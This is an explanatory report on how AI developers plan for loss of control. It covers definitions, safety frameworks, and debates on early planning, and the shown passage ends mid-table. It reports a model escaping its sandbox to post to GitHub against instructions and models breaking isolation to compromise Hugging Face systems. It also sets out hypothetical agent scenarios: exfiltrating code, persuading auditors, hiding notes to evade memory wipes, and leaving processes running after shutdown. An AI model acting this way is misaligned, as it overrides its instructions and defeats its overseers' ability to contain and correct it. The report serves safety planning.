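# How AI developers plan for loss of control and catastrophic failure before building powerful systems

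## What loss of control means and what a developer's plan contains

In AI safety, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time, treat it as one of a few severe risks that they need to plan for in advance. They publish their plans as safety frameworks, which list the severe risks a company tests for and the measures it will take against them. Most of the events these frameworks cover have never happened. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that there have been no catastrophic losses of control so far, so planners cannot use the usual method of estimating the risk from past accidents. They have to work instead from written scenarios, tests and definitions, and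 the definitions differ.

### Three definitions of loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines loss of control in terms of a single model, as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI gives two examples. One is a model that evades the controls of its developer or user. The other is a model that acts on its own in a way that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

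Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had over 100 expert contributors and advisers from more than 30 countries. They reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

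Carlucci and colleagues consider a narrower setting, internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it. In this setting, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm.

All three definitions describe something people can no longer do. None requires the machine to be hostile or conscious. They differ on how many systems are involved, how quickly things go wrong, and whether the loss can be reversed.

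| | OpenAI | Bengio and colleagues | Carlucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | One model | One or more systems | AI-made changes inside a company |
| Speed | Left open | Fast or slow | Can build up with no single dramatic failure; the test is whether people can act in time |
| Recovery | Left open | Extremely costly or impossible | Possible, perhaps, but too late to prevent serious harm |

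An episode described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how much these definitions differ. Staff had told an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, to post its results on a programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat program. The benchmark's own instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Under OpenAI's wording, the model evaded its developer's controls. Under the wording of Bengio and colleagues, this was nowhere near a loss of control, since OpenAI could cut off access to the model and did. The result is mixed under the test that Carlucci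 and colleagues propose, because nobody stopped the action in time or could fully undo it, but the harm was slight.

A developer that uses the broad wording will record many small events and some false alarms. The narrow wording gives it a clear category for emergencies, but it may well record nothing there until an incident that is too late to fix. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow wording to focus emergency planning on catastrophic cases, which it divides by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses slightly softer wording, "no clear path to regaining control". A company probably needs both definitions, the broad one for monitoring and the narrow one for its emergency plan.

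In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint, that most writers on the subject never say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees and depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A company might lose control of one coding agent but keep control of the data centre where the agent runs. People can also lose control of things they care about, such as the food supply, without any AI gaining control of them. This definition covers far more than developers plan for. Bengio and colleagues likewise set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. But the idea of degrees is useful to planners because it lets them ask which means of control still work, rather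 than only whether control has been lost.

### Misuse, malfunction and catastrophe

Misuse is harm that a person does with a system, as when a fraudster has a model write scam messages. The model is doing what its user asked. An ordinary malfunction is a failure that leaves people in charge. If a model cites a legal precedent that does not exist, somebody can check the citation, strike it out and stop using the model. Bengio and colleagues also class loss of control as a malfunction, but they separate it from reliability failures like this one. The cause that worries them most is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, users or society.

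Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Someone could instruct a system to escape oversight, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore allows for intentional as well as accidental scenarios, including a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system. A plan that assigns misuse to one team and loss of control to another can miss cases that involve both.

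Catastrophe, unlike loss of control, is defined by the size of the harm and not its cause. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic, the level its framework addresses, if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A terrorist attack carried out with a model's help could pass that threshold while the model remained fully under control, and a model could escape its developer's control without hurting anyone. Such thresholds are conventions, and OpenAI notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The "single incident" condition matters more than the exact figures, because it suits an explosion or an epidemic but is poorly suited to the slow erosion of oversight that Carlucci and colleagues describe, which may involve no distinct incident.

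### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues describe several stages in a model's development and use. Staff first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. The developer pauses this training at intervals to run tests. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and tools, to make a system. The company may deploy that system internally before offering it to customers, and it continues to monitor and update the system after release. The stages overlap, and a developer may return a model to training after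 it has been in use.

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) warned that a high-risk model can do harm even before release if it leaks, if somebody steals it, or if something goes wrong while the developer is using it internally. Internal use has become the most pressing of these risks. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and the setting in which it works. The setting matters because a customer-service chatbot has access to very little, while an agent inside an AI company may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and potentially, as Carlucci and colleagues note, the pipelines that train and test the agent itself.

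Models still in development carry a risk of their own. They may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges, and testers sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of cyberattack ability, run with reduced safeguards, in which OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, without having been told to target it.

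In August 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By November, it had set a different main task for each stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: containing models in sandboxes during research, testing alignment and monitoring closely during internal deployment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. OpenAI also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would add a checkpoint in the middle of training, months before there is a product to approve.

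### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks centre on a conditional commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place or stop". The rest of the document covers how the company will find out whether a model can do X, what Y is and who decides.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a template for a developer's plan, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It takes the point of view of an invented developer and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The developer first identifies risks, which always include loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. For every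 risk, the developer also defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its present models have not reached, and estimates when they may reach it. Other parts of the template set standards for the tests, for monitoring after release and for the report on each model. They also assign responsibility and explain how the developer will prepare for serious incidents and revise the framework.

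One of METR's sample tiers shows how these parts fit together. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take a human expert eight hours or more, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers. Before developing such a model, the company must have security strong enough to stop most thieves, guard against the model copying itself out of the company's systems, and disclose the capability to government bodies and the public. Before using the model internally, the company must limit and monitor what the model can access, try to break those limits, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration of AI research. A governance board and an outside organisation should both approve the safety case. The only further requirement for external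 release is to monitor how customers use the model to speed up AI development. The most demanding requirements therefore apply before release, which makes sense if the danger comes from a model working inside the company. METR cautions that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient for their tiers.

Real frameworks vary more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and counts how many contain each of nine parts.

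| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against dangerous use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
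| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy will change | 12 |

Every company promises safeguards, oversight and revision. Fewer say when they would stop, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, though a threshold means little without such testing. The counts also make some companies look better than they should, because they record whether a part is present and not how firm it is. METR credits xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with capability thresholds, although xAI writes only of thresholds that it "may utilize". Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a generic developer's chain of command from published frameworks, regulation and similar documents, and could not find a named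 person with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a system. Such a person may well exist inside each company, as they note, but an outsider cannot tell.

Loss of control is a fairly recent addition to these documents. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed it by name. Google DeepMind listed misalignment, and several others covered the problem indirectly, through a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Within months, more developers addressed loss of control directly. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for it, OpenAI made it one of four risk categories in May, and Chin and colleagues report that Meta now addresses it too.

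### Origins and the order of the work

The practice dates from September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, building on a concept that METR had introduced that year. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4. In October 2023, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government issued its *Emerging Processes* paper, which described nine processes that companies could choose to adopt. The first, "responsible capability scaling", meant assessing risks before development, setting thresholds in advance, attaching safeguards to each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Sixteen companies made similar commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies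 by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists others that had signed but published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California and the European Union have since made parts of this voluntary practice legally required.

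Planning has a natural order, though companies do not always follow it. A developer first has to decide whether to plan at all for a capability that does not yet exist. If it does plan, it writes failure scenarios, which are chains of steps leading from a cause to a severe harm, and uses them to identify which abilities to watch. It sets a threshold for each ability and tests its models during development for signs that they are approaching one. The safeguards required at a threshold take time to build, so the developer has to start early on both the safeguards and the argument that they will be enough. When a model nears or crosses a threshold, somebody must decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. The company also prepares and rehearses an emergency response in case the safeguards fail, revises its plans when real incidents reveal faults in them, and lets outsiders check the whole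 process.

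## Whether to plan before the capability exists

A developer that suspects a future model might escape its control can start building safeguards now, wait until tests show that the danger is close, or decide not to build the model. Building safeguards early takes engineers and computing power away from other work, and the danger may never arise. Waiting keeps those resources free for longer but leaves less time to build the safeguards. If the developer doesn't build the model, whatever good it would have done is lost, and a competitor may build it anyway.

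### The case for starting early

The classic statement of the case is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The paper works through one of these conditional commitments in detail. The developer first names a "tripwire" capability, in this case the ability to coach a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only if even a determined user could not extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. It would probably have to pause development earlier, once tests suggested that the tripwire was near.

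People who think the danger is imminent and people who think it will never come can both accept such a commitment, because the sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing. This works less well when the safeguard takes a long time to build, because somebody has to pay for it while the sceptics still think it unnecessary.

Time is nonetheless the main reason to start early. Karnofsky admits that preparing for models that do not exist yet is inherently difficult, but thinks it may be necessary if dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly and safeguards take long to develop. In 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything, and nobody could promise when the problem would be solved. Protecting a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, requires many security practices at once, and a failure in one can undo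 the rest. A company that has made a public commitment can work backwards from its own forecasts to see when each safeguard must be ready. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the next level of its policy. This is the company's own account, and hiring staff does not by itself produce a working safeguard, but public commitments are meant to prompt this kind of preparation. Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them.

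Some failures also cannot be corrected afterwards. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Loss of control over an AI system could be a failure of this type, because developers would lose the means of correcting the system.

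Loss of control need not be permanent, though. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, plotted 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. They distinguish "bounded" losses, which people could contain, though doing so might require great sacrifice, from "strict" ones such as human extinction. A company could learn from a bounded loss but not from a strict one, though even a bounded loss would do more harm than anyone would choose to accept for the sake of learning.

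The last argument for deciding early is that commercial pressure is weaker before a model exists, when no customers are waiting for it and no team has spent a year on it. Once it is finished, the people who judge its safeguards also know what a delay would cost. A rule written beforehand can help them resist that pressure, but Karnofsky does not expect voluntary rules to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation to follow. He also allows for escape clauses, under which a company may drop its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if they all have one and each distrusts the others, it is unclear whether any of them is bound. Companies can also rewrite their rules, as Anthropic has done repeatedly since 2023, so the rules in force when a model is finished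 may differ from those first published.

### Planning for the wrong system

The obvious objection to planning early is that nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. OpenAI ran into a similar problem after it began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

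Yudkowsky's essay contains a grimmer example, although he uses it to make a different point. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 but left the forested Ardennes more lightly defended. Its generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, by which time French troops would be in position. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to win. The French had considered how long their own response would take, but they overestimated how much warning they would get.

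One reply is that a plan can be useful even if it is wrong about the threat. Karnofsky points out that many different threats call for the same safeguards, especially strong security for model weights, and that these would plausibly help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that companies should develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them. Under this approach, companies would expect their first plan to have faults and would correct them in later versions.

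Stix and colleagues avoid the forecasting problem in another way. They think too little is known about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so they concentrate on what people can decide: the setting in which a system works, its "affordances" (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions. For each affordance, the developer asks whether the task needs it, lists everything the system could do with it, and restricts it as far as is feasible. An agent that summarises bug reports, for instance, does not need to change the company's code. A developer can apply this rule now, without predicting what the agent will later be able to do.

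The restrictions have to hold to be useful, and OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox in only an hour. Stix and colleagues also expect economic pressure to give AI systems wider access over time. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Limits on access can delay this state, but once society reaches it, people would have to indefinitely prevent anything that could trigger a loss of control.

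Early planning is probably the wrong approach for some harms. Karnofsky concedes that risks which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that companies may do better to notice them and react. Carlucci and colleagues worry about the gradual loss of oversight inside a company, which seems to be a risk of this kind.

### Learning from deployment

OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) to arrive in a single leap. If that were true, a developer could only practice for the moment by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.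 Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, watches what happens, and uses what it finds to build the next tests and safeguards.

The best recent evidence for this comes from the model that posted its benchmark results to GitHub against instructions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught such behaviour, and OpenAI learned of it only when staff began using the model. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited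 access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

It is hard to imagine a committee writing those tests in advance. Still, OpenAI was assessing its own work, the replays did not always reproduce the misbehaviour, and several weeks is a short time. The episode also depended on preparation. Before anyone knew what would go wrong, OpenAI had limited the model's use, was watching it, and had a way to pause it. And the failures were small enough to learn from. Iterative deployment comes too late to prevent harm done during testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

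OpenAI accepts much of this. In its account of iterative deployment, it writes that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Its chief global affairs officer went further in September 2026, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safeguards "must continue to stay ahead of capabilities" (Lehane, 2026), which requires starting work on them before the capabilities arrive. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

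Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities do not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. If so, DeepMind can test its safety methods step by step and does not yet need methods that would work on arbitrarily capable AI. The paper adds that foresight is still necessary, and that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins.

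The assumption also relates capabilities to inputs such as research effort, not to time. If AI systems take over much of the research, capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still become dangerous within a much shorter time. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with two of their main critics, the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario say that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. Even a developer that has learned a great deal from earlier models may then have very little time to apply it to the next one.

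### Resilience instead of foresight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that approaches based on identifying risks in advance suit it poorly. They prefer resilience, which means acting now to be better able to limit damage from whatever happens. In their example, a model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to tell marketing from phishing, so email filters and browser protections do more good than restrictions on the model.

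Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would trust a badly misaligned system with important decisions. A robot that broke traffic laws because somebody had asked it to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before then.

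The asteroid comparison is less reassuring for AI developers, because the astronomers had seven years and needed far less time for their measurements. A developer cannot count on research to produce an answer before the model arrives. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly tests the robot example. OpenAI did stop and repair the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the model had already got past the earlier evaluations and into use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power, but they regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as the ability to examine the system's internals. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", is less confident. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects classifying risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

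The two sides disagree more about what to prepare than about whether to prepare. Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including early warning systems and requirements to report incidents, have to be in place before the harm occurs. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), says that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids need help with their defences now. It mainly criticizes government restrictions on what companies may release, which they think need a stronger justification when nobody has yet shown the harm. That objection applies much less to a company that decides to build a better monitor for its own models. Resilience in the wider world is also of limited use while the model is still inside the developer's network, where the developer has to provide the first line of defence.

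*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, tries to draw on both sides. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer does not need to know in advance how a model will go wrong, but it makes a top priority of building and testing safeguards that would let it notice a misaligned model and correct course.

### Plans as false assurance

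A plan can also do harm by making people complacent. A company with a published framework can point to it whenever somebody asks why it is building the system. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and development has continued. No company made that commitment, and perhaps it would have been a bad one, since a deceptive answer in a laboratory is far from a disaster. But the conditions in today's frameworks may prove just as easy to explain away once models meet them.

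Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, so "the condition has not been met" means only that the tests did not find the capability. The best defence of written plans is that they give outsiders something to check, and that a company without one would hardly be more cautious. Nobody can observe the same company with and without its plan, so the charge that plans make companies less cautious is hard to prove or dismiss.

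### The claim that no plan suffices

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the choice between planning early and planning late. They want an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds such an AI "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

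The core of the book's argument is in its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. A developer can safely run experiments only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. Good behaviour from an AI that cannot take over is poor evidence that it will behave well when it can. The supplement compares this to testing whether a colleague would make a good dictator by putting him in mock charge of a town whose people can still beat him up. Fooling a weak AI into believing that it could take over does not solve the problem, because an AI that people can fool is not the one they need to worry about. Every conclusion from the laboratory therefore depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and the first full test of that theory comes only when an AI is able to kill everyone.

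The usual answer is that people sometimes get hard things right the first time. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing and explains that engineers manage this by first working in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He adds that developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI trying to take over. But he acknowledges the central worry that AI may not allow such practice. Yudkowsky replies with the example of the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months in space. This happened despite ground tests, earlier missions and an excellent grasp of the physics, and AI developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood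 that physics.

One commenter on that essay said that everyone accepts that some lessons carry over from weaker to stronger systems, and that the disagreement is about how many. That seems right, and neither side has an estimate. Kraus similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is past the point of no return. Without such a break, each generation of models might help make the next one safe. A misaligned system might also fail to take over, especially if companies had tightened their security and were monitoring it closely.

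Yudkowsky answers that gradual events can still happen too fast to respond to. The German army crossed the Ardennes one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences. The argument is strongest as a limit on what tests can show, and much weaker as support for the near-certainty expressed in the book's title. Even so, a developer that takes it half seriously needs a plan that allows for not building the system.

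### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer needs a new monitoring system before it can safely run a model with some dangerous capability. The lead time, which is the time needed to build and check the safeguard, is nine months. The warning time, from the first clear sign of the capability to the capability itself, is four months. Work has to begin nine months before the capability arrives, and the sign comes only four months before. The developer must therefore start five months before the first sign:

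9 months − 4 months = 5 months

If the developer waits for the sign, the safeguard will be five months late. The developer can't know in advance when the sign will appear, so it has to act on a forecast or on earlier, weaker evidence. It also has to allow for error in its estimate of the warning time. If the warning time could be anywhere from one month to ten, the right starting date could be anywhere from eight months before the sign to one month after it.

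Whether the safeguard is worth building is a separate question. Suppose it costs $20 million, there is a 2% chance that the threat is real, the loss would be $10 billion, and the safeguard would avert half of it. The expected loss averted is the product of the last three figures:

0.02 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $100 million

Building now has an expected net gain of $80 million, even though there is a 98% chance the company will never need what it built.

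If the company waits, it pays only if the threat turns out to be real. With nine months' warning and perfect tests, its expected spending falls from $20 million to $400,000 and it still gets the full benefit. With four months' warning, the safeguard arrives five months late. If the loss would build up evenly over 20 months, the company misses a quarter of the benefit.

| Choice | Expected spending | Expected loss averted | Net gain |
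|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| Wait, with nine months' warning | $0.4 million | $100 million | $99.6 million |
| Wait, with nine months' warning, but tests miss one real threat in five | $0.3 million | $80 million | $79.7 million |
| Wait, with four months' warning | $0.4 million | $75 million | $74.6 million |
| Spend $2 million on design now, which cuts the lead time to four months, and the other $18 million only if the sign appears | $2.4 million | $100 million | $97.6 million |

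Waiting is best only when the warning is long and the tests are good. When the warning is short, the best choice in the table is to do the slow part early and leave the expensive part for later. *Radical Optionality* similarly urges governments to build capacity now because they cannot know what powerful AI will require of them.

The company could also wait and, if the sign appears, hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. With four months' warning, this is better than building the safeguard now if the five-month delay costs less than about $980 million. This option requires the company to follow through on holding the model back.

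The 2% is the weakest number in this calculation. If the true chance is 0.2%, building now loses $10 million on average, and if it is 20%, the gain is $980 million. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Calculating the break-even point partly answers this objection. Here the safeguard pays for itself on average if the chance is above 0.4%, and a planner may be able to judge whether it is without an exact figure. The calculation doesn't help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because the share of the loss that any safeguard averts would then be close to zero.

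### What evidence could settle the dispute

Developers could measure warning times and lead times by recording, for each dangerous capability, when tests first showed signs of it, when a model crossed the threshold, and when the safeguard was ready. After a few generations of models, planners would have a range of real intervals to use. DeepMind's evidence that ordinary scaling tends not to produce large jumps in capability comes from broad benchmarks, so it does not rule out a sudden jump in one narrow, dangerous skill.

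Developers can also partly test how far lessons carry over from one model to the next. Before training a new model, a developer could use its experience with the current one to predict how the new one will misbehave, then publish how accurate the predictions were. Accurate predictions would support OpenAI's confidence in learning step by step, while frequent surprises would be a reason to leave wider safety margins and start work earlier. Companies can stage attempts to get past their own monitors and security as well, which gives some evidence about whether a misaligned system would succeed. None of these tests covers the last step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, from systems that could not overpower everyone to systems that could.

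The dispute is also partly about values. Some people count extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit calculations involving infinities tend to produce absurd results. They also hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which puts the burden of proof on those who fear the technology. Kraus finds the case for doom unproven but still thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. On that view, the developer has to show that the system is safe.

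## Writing failure scenarios

To test for a failure or guard against it, a planner needs a chain of events that specifies the system, its job and its access, what it does with that access, and why nobody stops it in time. "The system might escape control" is too vague. Scenarios this specific are rare even in writing about AI risk. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted a published definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' safety frameworks refer to expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but not to any structured way of looking for hazards.

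### Working out who controls what

Mylius tried out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail, defence and car making. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning the outcomes the organisation cannot accept, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions.
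2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, or "control action", ask how it could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when they should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Write the scenarios that would explain each unsafe action.

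Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA, after considering several older methods. In a fault tree, for example, analysts trace a disaster back to broken parts and usually assume an identifiable event set it off. A gradual loss of control may involve no broken parts and no such event. Analysts could also estimate the probability of each step towards disaster, but there is no agreed list of steps.

Mylius applied the method to an imagined AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can edit a code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this set-up, so Mylius could compare the results with it. The analysis covered only the threat that the agent might smuggle out secret code. It started from six losses and 18 hazards.

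One of the control actions was shutting the agent down. In Mylius's scenario for it, the team running the safeguards catches the agent trying to send code out but does not shut it down, because that would delay an important research project. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the agent talks a human auditor into approving its work. In a third, the command that wipes the agent's memory between tasks has a bug, and nobody notices because nobody checks that the wipe succeeded. In the fourth, the agent gets around the wipe by hiding notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit.

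These scenarios brought out human and organisational causes that the safety case had not made explicit, though it was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. No second team attempted the same problem without the method, so the exercise does not show that STPA does better than a good workshop. A pilot at Google gives some evidence of STPA's practical value. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But Google was studying the reliability of its services and could compare the results with real incidents, which an AI developer planning for its first serious loss of control cannot do.

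### A coding agent with access to training systems

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside their generic AI company. This example follows their analysis but gives the agent a more specific job in which it can change the code that trains and tests the company's models.

The outcome to prevent is the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. Three of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list are especially relevant to this agent. The agent may work too fast for its overseers to notice and intervene. Staff may accept its changes without an effective independent check. It may also influence the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.

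The control structure has three controllers. A safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent is also a controller because it writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase. The table shows the remaining steps for four control actions, along with a requirement that would address each scenario.

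| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | A scenario that explains it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team stops the agent | Too late | The alert waits in a queue while automated systems pick up the harmful change | Hold the agent's changes until the monitor has checked them |
| Engineer reduces its permissions | Too late to have any effect | The agent still has a login issued before the change | Cancel existing logins at the same time |
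| Engineer stops the agent | The stop is incomplete | Other processes that the agent started keep running | Be able to cut off network access and credentials as well |
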